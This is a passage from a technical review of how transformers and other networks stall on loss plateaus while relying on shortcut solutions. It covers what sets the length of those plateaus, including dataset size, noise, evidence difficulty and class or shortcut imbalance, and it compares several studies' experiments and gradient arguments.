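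In the XOR task, the result of the comparison determines the label, so the network gets direct feedback on the comparison. In the main image task, the feedback is indirect, because the match signal helps only in combination with the pictures. One of Hoffmann and colleagues' additional tasks suggests that this difference matters a great deal. The network again had to compare two digits, each a 1 or a 2. If they matched, it had to name the garment at the top right, and if not, that garment's colour. At the default temperature, all four runs had a Eureka-moment, at epoch 12 on average. Lowering the temperature to 1/3 delayed it to epoch 21.

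This task used the same digits and softmax as the main task, where the wait was 207 epochs. But here a match rules out every colour as the answer, and a mismatch rules out every garment, so comparing the digits lowers the loss by itself. The answer is also always in the same picture, so the network doesn't have to choose between two positions. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences, but it does show that softmax alone doesn't make comparing the digits slow.

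On a harder comparison, however, changing the softmax was not enough. The digits ranged from 1 to 4, and the network had to check whether both were below 3 or both were at least 3. None of the four runs with the default temperature succeeded, nor did any with a temperature of 1/3 or with NormSoftmax, although the researchers had not tuned the methods for this task.

The experiments support a narrower claim than Hoffmann and colleagues' original one. Softmax can keep attention away from the digits once it has settled on the clothing, and changing softmax can shorten the delay from hundreds of epochs to a few dozen. But softmax does not explain why the network attends to the clothing first, or why plateaus also occur with linear attention. More likely, the delay arises because the network cannot use the digits until it has learned several things that depend on one another. Training the image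 transformer with linear attention on the main task would test this explanation, which predicts that a plateau should remain, though it may be shorter.

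## How long the shortcut lasts and when it stays

A transformer may keep a partial solution for a long time if it has to learn several things together before any of them helps. How long depends on the amount of data, the learning rate, the difficulty of the evidence and the random seed. Some runs still rely on the partial solution when training stops. Sahasrabudhe's selector task gives the most detailed measurements, because the height of its plateau can be calculated in advance with simple arithmetic.

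### Height and length of the plateau

When K = 10, the selector determines which of ten answers is correct for each string. With 1,000 strings, this gives D = 10,000 training examples, and a model that ignores the selector has a loss of at least ln 10 = 2.30 nats. The loss of Sahasrabudhe's transformer, which has four layers and about 600,000 parameters, levelled off at that value and left the plateau after 1,850 steps. The waiting time is the number of steps until the loss first falls below half of ln K.

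With 1,000 strings, raising K from 3 to 36 lengthened the wait from 450 to 8,750 steps. But a larger K also means more examples, so Sahasrabudhe varied K while holding the number of examples, D, constant. With 10,000 examples, the wait was about 1,600 steps whether K was 5, 10, 20 or 36. With 20,000 examples, it was about 3,950 steps for every K. The number of candidates therefore affects the height of the plateau but not its length, which depends on the size of the dataset. Over the whole range, the wait grew roughly as D^1.19, so doubling the data made it about 2.3 times as long.

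Much of this growth occurs because every step used 128 examples, so each example comes up less often in a larger dataset. The network needed 19 passes through the data with 3,000 examples and 31 with 36,000 (a conversion from steps that is not in the paper), so the number of passes less than doubled while the dataset grew twelvefold.

The task's description gives no rule for finding the answer to a new pair of string and selector, so the network seems to have to memorise every pair. Memorising alone may account for much of the delay. Sahasrabudhe also trained networks on the reverse task, naming the string given the answer. That task has no ambiguity and needs no selector, yet it took 2,650 steps instead of 600 for K = 5, and 13,050 instead of 7,600 for K = 36. In the image task, a single matching rule covers all the images, so the scaling with D may not carry over to it.

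The shortcut also appears in another memory task. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on invented biographies. The networks quickly learned how common each birthplace or employer was, then stayed on a plateau before they learned facts about individuals. Averaged over five seeds, the plateau's length was nearly proportional to the number of people. The researchers suggest that the network may be stuck at a point where the gradient is small, or that it may need several biographies of a person before it can link the facts to that person. They think the near-proportional growth supports the second explanation. However, the plateau disappeared when they gave a new network the attention patterns of a fully trained one, so learning where to attend also contributes to the delay.

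The exact exponent of 1.19 is not very reliable. In a separate comparison of architectures, Sahasrabudhe's transformers gave an exponent of 1.70. Most of the waiting times come from one run each, and the paper variously reports the wait for K = 20 as 3,200, 3,950 and about 8,700 steps. In nine settings where all three seeds escaped, the standard deviation was between 22% and 71% of the mean.

### Does the network solve all the strings at once?

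Sahasrabudhe also checked whether the network masters the strings one after another. The test covered 200 strings and counted a string as solved if the network answered correctly at least 80% of the time. At half the waiting time, the network had solved none. By one and a half times the waiting time, it had solved 99% for K = 10. Sahasrabudhe concludes that a shared circuit starts to work for all strings at once.

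If the network solved whole strings one by one, most strings would be at either 100% accuracy or the chance level of 10%. If it learned each pair of string and selector independently, every string would improve at about the same pace. The last two columns give the share of solved strings that each possibility predicts, calculated for this report from the mean accuracies in the same test, with K = 10.

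| Share of the waiting time | Mean accuracy | Strings solved (measured) | Predicted, string by string | Predicted, pair by pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 15.4% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| 97% | 64.5% | 31.5% | 61% | 25% |
| 151% | 96.9% | 99% | 97% | 99.7% |

The measurements rule out learning string by string. They are close to the prediction for learning pair by pair, and the results for K = 20 also fit that prediction. A shared circuit could produce these results, but so could memorising 10,000 pairs one by one, so the test doesn't show that the network learns the pairs together. Mean accuracy at the halfway point was already above 10%, which suggests that the network had begun to use the selector while the loss curve still looked flat.

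### A saddle with a shallow way out

On the plateau, the network gives each of a string's ten answers a probability of 0.1. Each of the ten examples with that string pulls the output toward a different answer. These pulls cancel, so the gradient is close to zero even though a much better solution exists.

Sahasrabudhe measured the curvature of the loss at this point and found a saddle, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. For K = 20, the strongest upward curvature was about 2.8 and the strongest downward curvature was about 0.005, or 560 times weaker. During the plateau, successive changes to the weights pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.04 (1 would mean the same direction). When the loss dropped, the similarity rose to about 0.8. In this account, the weights move without a consistent direction over a nearly flat region until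 the changes happen to line up with the direction that leads out of it.

The curvature alone doesn't predict how long the shortcut lasts. With plain gradient descent and the learning rate of 0.001, a small displacement in the downward direction would grow by a factor of 1.000005 per step and take about 460,000 steps to grow tenfold. The actual networks escaped within thousands of steps, probably because AdamW takes relatively large steps where gradients are small.

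The network also changes internally before the loss falls. The selector-shuffle gap, which shows whether the output depends on the selector, appeared on average about half a waiting time before the drop. Sahasrabudhe attributes this to one attention head in the first layer that carries information from the selector. Disabling that head raised the loss by only about 0.02 nats before the transition, but in the middle of the transition it raised the loss by 1.41 nats for K = 10 and 1.72 for K = 20. For K = 10, though, disabling any one of the other three heads in that layer mid-transition raised the loss almost as much, by 1.27 to 1.30 nats. The shuffle gap is therefore the main evidence that something useful forms on the plateau, and the role of a single head is less certain.

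### Does noise keep the network there?

Each training step uses a small random batch, so its gradient differs from the average over all the data. A higher learning rate amplifies this noise. In Sahasrabudhe's single-seed runs, raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.002 made the shortcut last 7,550 steps instead of 2,100. At 0.005, the shortcut lasted for the whole run.

Training on more examples made runs more likely to stay on the shortcut. Each setting had three seeds and a limit of 50,000 steps. With 5,000 examples, every run left the shortcut at learning rates up to 0.01. With 36,000 examples, all three seeds left it at a learning rate of 0.001, but at least one failed to at 0.002.

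Sahasrabudhe argues that this pattern rules out a barrier. If the network had to cross a barrier to leave the plateau, the added noise from a higher learning rate should shorten the wait. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, studied a real barrier in deep linear networks trained with a penalty on large weights. When the weights for a feature are near zero, increasing them adds more to the penalty than it gains in accuracy, so a network that doesn't use the feature must cross a barrier to start using it. Networks that started behind such a barrier stayed there for about 5,500 epochs, while one with random initial weights found the full solution in about 10. More noise shortened the wait, and the logarithm of the wait fell as the theory of escape over a barrier predicts.

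Sahasrabudhe proposes an entropic force to explain the opposite effect on the selector task. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) illustrates the idea with a simple model in which random noise pushes a system towards flatter regions, with a force proportional to the strength of the noise. If the plateau is flatter than its surroundings, noise would tend to push the network back towards it.

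This explanation is unproved, and the evidence for it is mixed. A higher learning rate makes every step larger as well as noisier, so the 3.6-fold effect could come from step size alone. The effect is also less regular in the runs with three seeds. For K = 10, the average wait rose from 5,950 steps at a learning rate of 0.003 to 9,867 at 0.005, then fell to 8,533 at 0.007.

Changing the batch size gives an even weaker result. The network needed 23,200 steps with batches of 32 and only 1,000 with batches of 512, but smaller batches contain fewer examples. It needed about 742,000 examples with batches of 32, about 410,000 with batches of 128 or 256, and 512,000 with batches of 512. Measured in examples, learning was slowest with the noisiest batches but not fastest with the least noisy ones. Sahasrabudhe also replaced 20% of the answers with wrong candidates, which made the wait 16 times as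 long, but wrong answers make the selector less informative as well as adding noise.

Plateaus also occur without any noise from batches, though noise may lengthen them. In the task with four numbers, Hoffmann and colleagues used the entire training set for every step, and two of the five networks still had no Eureka-moment in 10,000 epochs. The equations that Zucchet and colleagues derived for sparse attention also predict a long plateau, even though they contain no gradient noise. Sahasrabudhe suggests a better test, which is to add random noise directly to the gradients while leaving the learning rate, batches and labels unchanged.

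### Networks without attention

Sahasrabudhe repeated the selector task with a recurrent network and a gated multilayer perceptron. In both, the loss stalled at ln K and later fell, and the plateaus also lengthened faster than the dataset grew, with exponents of 1.47 and 1.62. Plateaus on this task therefore don't depend on attention. This makes it harder to generalise from the image task, where a ResNet without attention learned the matching rule within three epochs.

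A two-layer linear network had a loss of ln K for all 30,000 steps, and its shuffle gap remained zero. The network can't combine the selector with the string, just as a linear network can't combine the match signal with the garments in the image task.

### Longer training on the image task

The balanced image task looks like a clear case of networks staying stuck. Across nine learning-rate schedules with four seeds each, the plain transformer had a Eureka-moment in only 4 of 36 runs, while the transformer with NormSoftmax had one in all 36. A longer warm-up, in which the learning rate rises slowly over the first 20 epochs, led to 14 successes, a temperature of 1/3 led to 20, and a rising temperature led to 25.

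All of these runs lasted 300 epochs. When Hoffmann and colleagues trained the plain transformer for 3,000 epochs, all four seeds succeeded with every schedule. So most of the 32 failed networks probably had not yet left the plateau when training ended. Consistent with this, gradients on the plateau become small but not zero, and the paper mentions that some seeds had not learned to compare the digits within 1,000 epochs.

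The improvement is larger than luck would explain. After 300 epochs, 32 of 36 runs were still stuck. If a stuck network had the same chance of escaping in every epoch, (32/36)^10, or 31%, would still be stuck after 3,000. That is about 11 of the 36 runs, and the probability that all 36 escaped would be roughly two in a million. Either the networks make progress on the plateau that the accuracy curve doesn't show, or the longer schedule itself helps, presumably because the learning rate stays high for more epochs. Gopalani and Hu's finding that attention improves before the loss falls makes hidden progress plausible.

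### Easy and hard evidence

Hoffmann and colleagues also varied the evidence. The table gives results for the plain transformer at the default temperature, again within 300 epochs.

| What decides which picture counts | Runs with a Eureka-moment | Average epoch |
|---|---|---|
| whether the two garments are in the same column | 4 of 4 | 14 |
| whether two digits have the same colour | 4 of 4 | 92 |
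| whether two photographs show the same kind of object (car or bird) | 3 of 4 | 188 |
| whether two digits match (main task) | 7 of 10 | 207 |
| whether two digits match, with no fixed positions | 0 of 4 | – |
| whether two digits from 1 to 4 belong to the same group | 0 of 4 | – |

They conclude that the difficulty of the evidence strongly affects whether and when a Eureka-moment comes. Position and colour are easy to extract from an image, while telling four kinds of handwritten digits apart and sorting them into groups is harder. The order in the table supports this, but the tasks also differ in other ways. In the colour task, for example, the network has to name digits instead of clothing. Feedback probably matters too, given how quickly the network learned to compare the same digits when they determined whether it had to name a garment or the garment's colour.

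The problem occurs with natural photographs as well as tiny images. In one version of the task, the evidence was two ImageNet pictures of dogs. A larger vision transformer had no Eureka-moment and reached only 41% accuracy, while the same network with NormSoftmax had one at epoch 131.

### Model size

Model size had no consistent effect in the image task. With four seeds per network, the default seven-layer network succeeded twice, a four-layer network three times and a ten-layer network twice. Changing the length of the vectors in each head didn't clearly help. A network with six heads and four layers succeeded on all four seeds, but it did not solve the version without fixed positions. With so few runs, only a very large effect would have been visible.

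Language models show a clearer trend with size. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined the Pythia models at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. One test was to continue a sequence of numbers that had started to repeat. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this in 143,000 steps, but all ten seeds at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, although the time varied widely between seeds of the same size.

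The two results are compatible. Baherwani and colleagues compared models that differed in size by a factor of almost 30, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues at most doubled any one dimension of a small network. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* describes the probability of success as changing gradually with size, even where each run either succeeds or fails. Four runs per size are too few to detect such a gradual change.

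### Slow, uncertain and impossible escapes

When training ends, a network that would escape the shortcut with more training can look the same as one that never would. The experiments include at least three different situations.

In the main image task, models escape the shortcut slowly but apparently always. All 36 runs of 3,000 epochs succeeded, whatever the schedule. If every run had the same probability of success, the exact 95% confidence interval for that probability has a lower bound of 90%.

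In other cases, the outcome depends on the seed or on how long the researchers train. Among the smaller Pythia models, some seeds had learned to continue the sequence by the last step and others had not. Small design choices can also change the outcome. Liao and Liang found that their networks escaped earlier when documents contained more repetition, and that halving one initial scaling factor in the attention scores kept their slowest case from escaping within 16,000 steps.

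The linear network can't get past the shortcut on the selector task because it can't represent the full solution, so more steps or more seeds would not help. It made no progress in 30,000 steps, but that result alone doesn't prove it never would.

If the network can represent the full solution, a run that ends with the network still using the shortcut shows only that the wait is longer than the run. In Sahasrabudhe's results, the setting with 36,000 examples and a learning rate of 0.002 counts as a failure under the 50,000-step limit. The paper also reports a waiting time of 68,350 steps for that setting, so a higher limit would have made it a success.

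Extrapolating from shorter runs doesn't settle the matter either. In a larger version of the selector task, with 200,000 examples and two selectors, a transformer was still on the plateau after 100,000 steps. Escape took 8,750 steps with 36,000 examples. If escape time grows as the number of examples to the power of 1.19, the larger run should have escaped after about 67,000 steps. With an exponent of 1.70, which Sahasrabudhe also measured, escape would take about 161,000 steps, so the network would need more training.

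Intervening in a stalled network can reveal more about why it is stuck than training it for longer. Baherwani and colleagues trained transformers to predict rows of cells in which each cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. With 512 cells per row, no network made any progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased the attention scores towards the relevant cells, the network learned the task almost immediately. The architecture could therefore represent the solution, and the obstacle was finding the correct attention pattern.

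Hoffmann and colleagues don't report longer runs or such an intervention for the grouped digits, but they expect that better settings would solve the task. None of the four runs succeeded within 300 epochs, but the true success rate could still be as high as 60%, and these runs don't show what would happen after 3,000 epochs.

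## What unequal probabilities change

Most of the plateaus so far come from tasks in which every value of the hidden variable is equally common. In experiments from July 2026, some transformers escaped a shortcut far more often when it was right 90% of the time than when it was right half the time. This is surprising because making one value more common makes the shortcut more accurate and leaves fewer examples that contradict it, which seems likely to prolong the plateau. Researchers use "imbalance" for three different things, and separating them helps explain the conflict.

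### Labels, hidden values and shortcuts

Probabilities can be unequal across labels, p(y), or across hidden values, p(z). If 90% of medical scans are healthy, the labels are unequal, and a network that answers "healthy" every time is right 90% of the time. In the image task where one target has a probability of 65%, the hidden values are unequal, but all ten garments remain equally common as labels. *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (2026) describes a similar situation in ordinary classification, where the classes are balanced but some kinds of example within a class are rare. Usually nobody knows how to divide the data into these groups, so counting labels doesn't reveal the problem.

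The third is a shortcut that agrees with the label at some rate r. "Always pick the likelier target" is such a shortcut. If the model recognizes clothing perfectly, this shortcut gives the correct label on a fraction q + (1 − q)/10 of the images, so r is 0.685 at q = 0.65 and 0.91 at q = 0.9.

The connection between q and r is only an analogy, because the balanced cases differ. With two possible labels, a shortcut with r = 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. In the image task at q = 0.5, the shortcut is still very useful, because always reading one picture gives r = 0.55, while always giving the same label would be right only 10% of the time. Experiments on r can therefore suggest what changing q might do, but they can't measure it.

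### The gradients at the prior

Suppose a network that has learned the prior recognises clothing perfectly, ignores the digits, and gives the top-right garment a probability of q and the other 1 − q. On images with two different garments, its average loss is H(q), the entropy of the prior. Using the digits would remove all of that loss, so H(q) is also the most the network can gain from learning to use them. This calculation is not in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper.

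When the network predicts the prior, the rare images, where the bottom-left picture counts, have larger gradients. The derivative of the loss with respect to the log-odds of the top-right garment is −(1 − q) on a common image and q on a rare one. The rare image's gradient is therefore q/(1 − q) times as large, or nine times as large at q = 0.9, but common images are then nine times as numerous. Weighted by frequency, the two groups' gradients have the same size, q(1 − q), and opposite signs, so they cancel and the network stays at the prior.

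The same gradients from the common and rare images add up once the network can tell the two groups apart. If the network raises the log-odds by a small amount ε when the digits match and lowers them by ε when they differ, the loss falls on every image. The derivative of the loss with respect to ε is −(1 − q) on the common images and −q on the rare ones, so the average is −2q(1 − q).

| q | Loss left to gain, H(q) | Gradient of a rare image relative to a common one | Total pull of each group, q(1 − q) | Signal for the evidence, relative to q = 0.5 |
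|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.25 | 100% |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.9 | 0.23 | 91% |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 9 | 0.09 | 36% |

A more unequal prior leaves less to gain from learning the evidence and weakens the training signal for it. Each image from the rarer class affects training more, but not by enough to make up for how few there are. If the wait before the model learns the evidence were inversely proportional to this signal, it would be 10% longer at q = 0.65 than at q = 0.5, and 2.8 times as long at q = 0.9.

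These figures are only a rough guide. AdamW rescales its updates, which could offset part of the slowdown. The calculation also assumes the network already has at least a faint internal signal for whether the digits match, and leaves out how hard that signal is to learn.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) derived the same factor in *Complexity Matters* for a shortcut that agrees with the label at rate r. If one part of a network has learned the calibrated shortcut, the gradient for learning the true rule in the rest of the network shrinks to 4r(1 − r) of its usual size, or about 4% when r = 0.99.

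Qiu and colleagues tested this with two-layer networks without attention, trained by stochastic gradient descent on strings of bits. The label was the parity of one set of bits (whether their product is +1 or −1), and the shortcut was the parity of a smaller, separate set. Stronger agreement between the shortcut and the label delayed learning of the true rule, as the formula predicts, but the delay was small up to a threshold and then grew sharply. They suggest that the shortcut's gradient exceeds the true rule's at the start of training only when the agreement is high enough. The formula applies only to networks that already rely on the shortcut, so it may not describe cases with weaker agreement. Even at r = 0.99, the networks eventually learned the true rule perfectly.

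### Unequal labels and the rare class

When one class is rarer than the other, the network's early move towards the optimal constant solution shows up as a drop in accuracy on the rare class. The network soon gives the common class the highest probability for every input, so accuracy on the rare class falls to zero, even if the untrained network got half of those examples right.

Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2023), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, call this the minority initial drop. In one of their experiments, with 60 examples of the common class for every rare one, it happened within the first epoch. They trace it to competition between the gradients of the two classes. For small enough steps, gradient descent lowers the loss on a given class only if

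1 + C cos α > 0

where α is the angle between the two classes' gradients, and C is the length of the other class's gradient divided by the length of this class's own. Each gradient is a sum over the examples of its class, so at the start of training C is roughly 60 for the rare class. The cosine then has to be above −1/60. Even an angle of 92 degrees, at which the gradients barely conflict, would make the rare class worse.

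Francazi and colleagues eliminated the drop by dividing each class's gradient by its own length before adding the two, which makes C in the formula equal to 1. After about 200 epochs, the network had surpassed the best performance that ordinary gradient descent reached in 3,500.

The same correction failed with small batches. At 60 to 1, a batch of 128 contains about two rare examples, and their average gradient often points in a poor direction, which rescaling doesn't fix. Filling every batch with equal numbers from each class avoided the drop in all the experiments.

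Researchers can make these corrections because they know every example's class, but ordinary data doesn't include labels for a hidden variable. Even with labels for z, equalising the two groups in the image task would only change q from 0.65 to 0.5. Transformers also stall at q = 0.5, so the correction would remove the preference for one target without teaching the network to use the digits.

Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, looked for the early drop in 30 public two-class datasets. Their networks were fully connected, with no attention. Accuracy on the common class reached 99% within three epochs, while training accuracy on the rare class usually fell to 0% before it recovered.

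The class ratio alone doesn't determine whether the early collapse occurs. In one exception, a dataset with a ratio of 110 to 1, the classes were so well separated that the network learned both at the same pace. In another, with a ratio of 111 to 1 but more than 1,290 rare examples, the network learned the rare class more slowly but without the collapse. These results agree with Francazi and colleagues' view that the imbalance acts through the gradients, which also depend on how difficult each class is.

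The networks eventually fitted almost all the training examples but remained worse at recognising new examples of the rare class. Mustapha and colleagues attribute this to the order of learning, with the network fitting the rare class last and only memorising it. A shortage of rare examples could have the same effect, and one of the datasets has only seven in total.

### A shortcut that helped when it was more reliable

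Chou and Hoang's experiments seem to contradict the gradient arithmetic. They trained transformers with one or two layers and one or two attention heads on their odd-or-even task, where the shortcut is to check only the largest of the five numbers. Each run used 16,384 examples and lasted 15,000 epochs, with 30 seeds per setting. They counted a run as generalising if, in at least one check during training, the model correctly classified every test example that contradicts the shortcut.

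| Network | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| one layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

The network with two layers and two heads rose from 0 to 23 successes in 30 runs, and the smallest network fell from 10 to 0. Both changes are far too large to be chance. The rise also appeared when the shortcut was to check the *first* number, with success rates of 0%, 67% and 77% for two layers and two heads. One-layer networks did best at r = 0.7 on that task, with 23% for one head and 33% for two.

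In two further tasks, the label was the sum's remainder after division by three, so a useless shortcut agrees with the label a third of the time (r = 0.33). When the shortcut was the first number's remainder, two-layer, two-head networks generalised in 93% of runs at r = 0.15, none at r = 0.33 and 90% at r = 0.5. How much the shortcut helps here seems to depend on how far r is from chance, in either direction.

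The effect was much weaker when the shortcut used the largest number's remainder, with success rates of 27%, 3% and 17%. On that task the smallest network did better than any two-layer network, with a 50% success rate at r = 0.5, so networks don't always need a second layer to benefit from imbalance. In all four tasks, though, two-layer networks never did better at the chance level than at another ratio.

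Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, was 0.1 in these results. At 0.4, the network with two layers and two heads still reached full accuracy in 70% of runs at r = 0.9, but most of those runs later returned to the shortcut, and only 20% of all runs kept the true rule. The smallest network never generalised on the main task at 0.4, whatever the ratio, so the harm that imbalance did to it in the table also depends on the weight decay.

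### Does saturation explain the escape?

Chou and Hoang propose that the shortcut has to saturate before a network can stop relying on it. Once a network has learned the shortcut well, the examples that agree with it have almost no loss, so their gradients vanish. The minority that contradict it still produce large gradients, which push the network towards the true rule. A two-layer network has room to learn that rule alongside the shortcut, while in a one-layer network the two compete for the same weights. At r = 0.5 the shortcut is useless, so it never saturates and this process doesn't start.

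Their main evidence is the ratio of gradient lengths between contradicting and agreeing examples, which is about 1 at r = 0.5 and much larger at r = 0.9. They computed the gradient of the loss separately on the two test sets, so the ratio compares typical examples of each kind and does not reflect how often each kind occurs in training.

In training, the average gradient is r times the gradient for agreeing examples plus 1 − r times the gradient for contradicting ones. If a network has settled on the shortcut, this sum is close to zero. The two gradients must then point in opposite directions, and the second must be r/(1 − r) times as long as the first. This is the balance from the image task, with r in place of q. (Weight decay and differences between training and test examples make it approximate.)

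| Network | r | Ratio if settled on the shortcut | Measured ratio | Runs that generalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one layer, one head | 0.7 | 2.33 | 2.37 | 7% |
| one layer, one head | 0.9 | 9.00 | 8.84 | 0% |
| two layers, two heads | 0.7 | 2.33 | 2.57 | 43% |
| two layers, two heads | 0.9 | 9.00 | 16.82 | 77% |

The one-layer networks matched the prediction closely, and their two gradients were almost exactly opposed, with cosine similarities of −0.95 and −0.98. We should therefore expect a ratio near 9 from a stuck network, and that ratio can't by itself explain why another network escapes. Weighted by frequency, the contradicting examples at r = 0.9 contribute 0.1 × 8.84 = 0.88 to the gradient for every 0.9 from the agreeing ones, so the minority doesn't dominate training. Francazi and colleagues point out the same relation for unequal classes, where the rare class's gradient exceeds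 the common one's by a factor equal to the imbalance ratio when gradient descent comes to rest.

Chou and Hoang also obtain r/(1 − r), but by counting examples, and they treat it as the minimum amplification. Since each gradient is an average within its own test set, the balance between the two gradients explains the number better. The gradients of the agreeing examples don't vanish either. At r = 0.9, a calibrated network gives the shortcut's answer a probability of 0.9, which leaves a loss of 0.11 nats on each agreeing example. To become more confident, the network would have to use something besides the shortcut, such as memorised exceptions.

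The ratio of 16.8 in the larger network is well above 9, but it was measured at the end of training, when most of these runs had already generalised. It also varies widely between runs (standard deviation 12.7). Both gradients can be tiny in a network that has learned the true rule, and their ratio is then weak evidence of what caused the escape. Measuring the two gradients just before each escape would be a better test. Chou and Hoang acknowledge that their analysis is correlational and leave causal interventions to future work.

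### The shortcut as a stepping stone

Another explanation is that a network learns part of the true rule when it learns this shortcut. To check whether the largest number is odd, it has to learn which numbers are odd, and it needs to learn the same thing to check whether the sum is odd.

Chou and Hoang's measurements support this. They scored how well an attention head's output separates odd from even numbers, with a maximum score of 0.867. In networks with two layers and two heads at r = 0.9, the score was already 0.80 when the shortcut was strongest and 0.86 when the networks generalised. At r = 0.5, the corresponding early score was only 0.29. But the smallest network reached 0.74 at r = 0.9 and never generalised, so separating odd from even numbers isn't enough for a network to generalise.

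The stepping-stone explanation also fits the tasks with remainders. At r = 0.15, the first number's remainder is usually the *wrong* answer, but a network still has to compute it to avoid that answer. At r = 0.33, computing the remainder doesn't help. Saturation predicts the same dip at the chance level, so these results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

A shortcut that shares no computation with the true rule could test whether saturation helps the model learn that rule. For example, an extra symbol in each sequence could agree with the label 90% of the time. If saturation helps, the symbol should help too. Qiu and colleagues ran a similar test, in which the shortcut and the true rule used separate bits, and a more reliable shortcut delayed learning of the true rule.

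That comparison favours the stepping-stone explanation, but the two studies differ in other ways. Chou and Hoang trained transformers on a fixed training set with AdamW, whereas Qiu and colleagues trained networks without attention on a constant supply of new examples with plain stochastic gradient descent. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) trained networks on the type of data Qiu and colleagues used and found that Adam led to higher test accuracy and less reliance on the shortcut than stochastic gradient descent did. The optimizer may therefore account for part of the disagreement.

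It is also unclear why the larger networks failed completely at r = 0.5. They may have memorised their training examples, which cover only 0.5% of the 3.2 million possible sequences, but this is a guess because Chou and Hoang tracked accuracy only on the two test sets. In an easier version with numbers from 0 to 10, the same amount of data covers 10% of the sequences. All ten networks with two layers and two heads generalised at r = 0.5 in that version, so balanced data is not always a problem.

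In the image task, a network that always reads the more likely picture learns to name garments, which is part of the full solution. But a network learns this equally well from the balanced task, and neither version of the shortcut trains it to compare digits. If the stepping-stone explanation is right, there is little reason to expect a high q to bring the same benefit as a high r.

### Making the simple solution less useful

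Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) varied the usefulness of a simple solution more directly in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*. They trained small transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. Every sequence came from a different chain, so the network had to work out the probabilities from the sequence itself. The best method predicts the next symbol from how often each symbol has followed the current one, while a simpler method uses only how often each symbol has occurred. The transformers learned the simpler method first, and their performance plateaued before they learned the better one.

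With two symbols, A and B, the usefulness of the simpler method depends on the chain. If A follows either symbol 80% of the time, a network needs only the frequencies to predict the next symbol. If each symbol repeats itself 90% of the time, A and B are equally common in the long run, so their frequencies don't help predict the next symbol. Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on several mixtures between these extremes and tested them all on the original mixture. When the frequencies were uninformative, the transformers learned much faster and had no long plateau.

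This supports the idea that a useful simple solution delays the full one. A calculation for a simplified version of the network also supports this, because the first training step no longer pushes strongly towards the simple solution when the frequencies are uninformative.

However, making A and B equally common in every chain also makes the evidence more useful. It raises the average squared correlation between neighbouring symbols from 1/6 in the original mixture to 1/3 (a calculation that is not in the paper). The faster learning could come from the weaker shortcut, the stronger evidence or both. The two are also linked in the image task, because a better prior leaves less loss for the evidence to reduce.

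The frequencies here vary from sequence to sequence, and the network has to read them from its input, whereas p(z) is the same for every image.

### When imbalance points to the evidence

Unequal probabilities can also help a network find the evidence. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (Yin, Banerjee and Singh, 2025) proves this for parity. The input is a long string of bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of an unknown subset of them. If all the bits are random and independent, gradient-based training can't find a large subset in a reasonable time from the labels alone. In the unbalanced version, the bits in the subset are all +1 or all −1 in a fixed share of the examples, though each bit on its own is still +1 half the time.

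With this imbalance and enough data, a one-layer transformer finds the relevant bits in a single training step. The proof uses the product of the label and two of the bits. If both bits are relevant, the product's average is positive and equals the share of examples in which all relevant bits agree. If either bit is irrelevant, the average is zero, so the gradient favours the relevant positions. The result covers only finding the positions, because the researchers designed the layer after attention to compute the parity of the relevant bits from their average.

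The same imbalance is harmful when the network learns the product step by step, with the correct intermediate results as additional labels. Yin and colleagues prove that learning in this setting always gets worse as the imbalance grows. If the relevant bits are always equal, training fails because the network can't tell which two bits belong to which step.

In the image task, whether imbalance reveals the evidence depends on how the researchers create the imbalance. Comparing two digits amounts to a parity of two bits. For two bits, the product in the proof is always 1, even in balanced data, so drawing matching pairs more often gives no additional hint. Making 1s more common does give a hint, because a single digit then provides partial information about the answer. A network could learn to use one digit first and the comparison later. The same value of q might therefore slow learning when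 matching pairs are drawn more often but speed it up when 1s are more common.

Imbalance can also help by making some of the evidence appear more often. Zucchet and colleagues made some people appear more often than others in some of their experiments with invented biographies. Each person's frequency was proportional to 1/rank^α, so α = 0 means equal frequencies and larger values favour a few people. The plateau before the transformers learned facts about individuals was shortest for α between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of the number of people.

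With 10,000 people and α = 0.7, the most common person appears about 200 times as often as they would if everyone appeared equally often, and the rarest about a third as often. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that a network learns from the people who appear often how to look up facts, and can then use the same attention patterns for everyone else. Too much imbalance lengthened the plateau again, probably because the network overfitted to a few people.

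After the plateau, however, unequal probabilities mean the network needs many more steps to learn facts about the rare people. The researchers avoided this by training on a small group first and then on everyone equally. When the number of people was large, networks trained this way had learned more by the end of training than networks trained on any fixed distribution the researchers compared.

This imbalance differs from raising q because it makes particular pieces of evidence more frequent without making it much more rewarding to ignore them.

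### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to have varied q over a range of values in a task where a network must find the target and then name it. Hoffmann and colleagues tried only 0.5 and 0.65, and gave no escape times for 0.65. The most relevant results come from tasks that also change something else.

| What becomes unequal | Effect on learning the full solution | What else changes |
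|---|---|---|
| labels (Francazi and colleagues) | slower for the rare class | fewer examples of that class |
| agreement of a separate shortcut (Qiu and colleagues) | slower | fewer contradicting examples |
| agreement of a related shortcut (Chou and Hoang) | more often successful in most two-layer networks | the shortcut teaches part of the rule |
| usefulness of symbol frequencies (Edelman and colleagues) | slower when frequencies are useful | the evidence becomes weaker |
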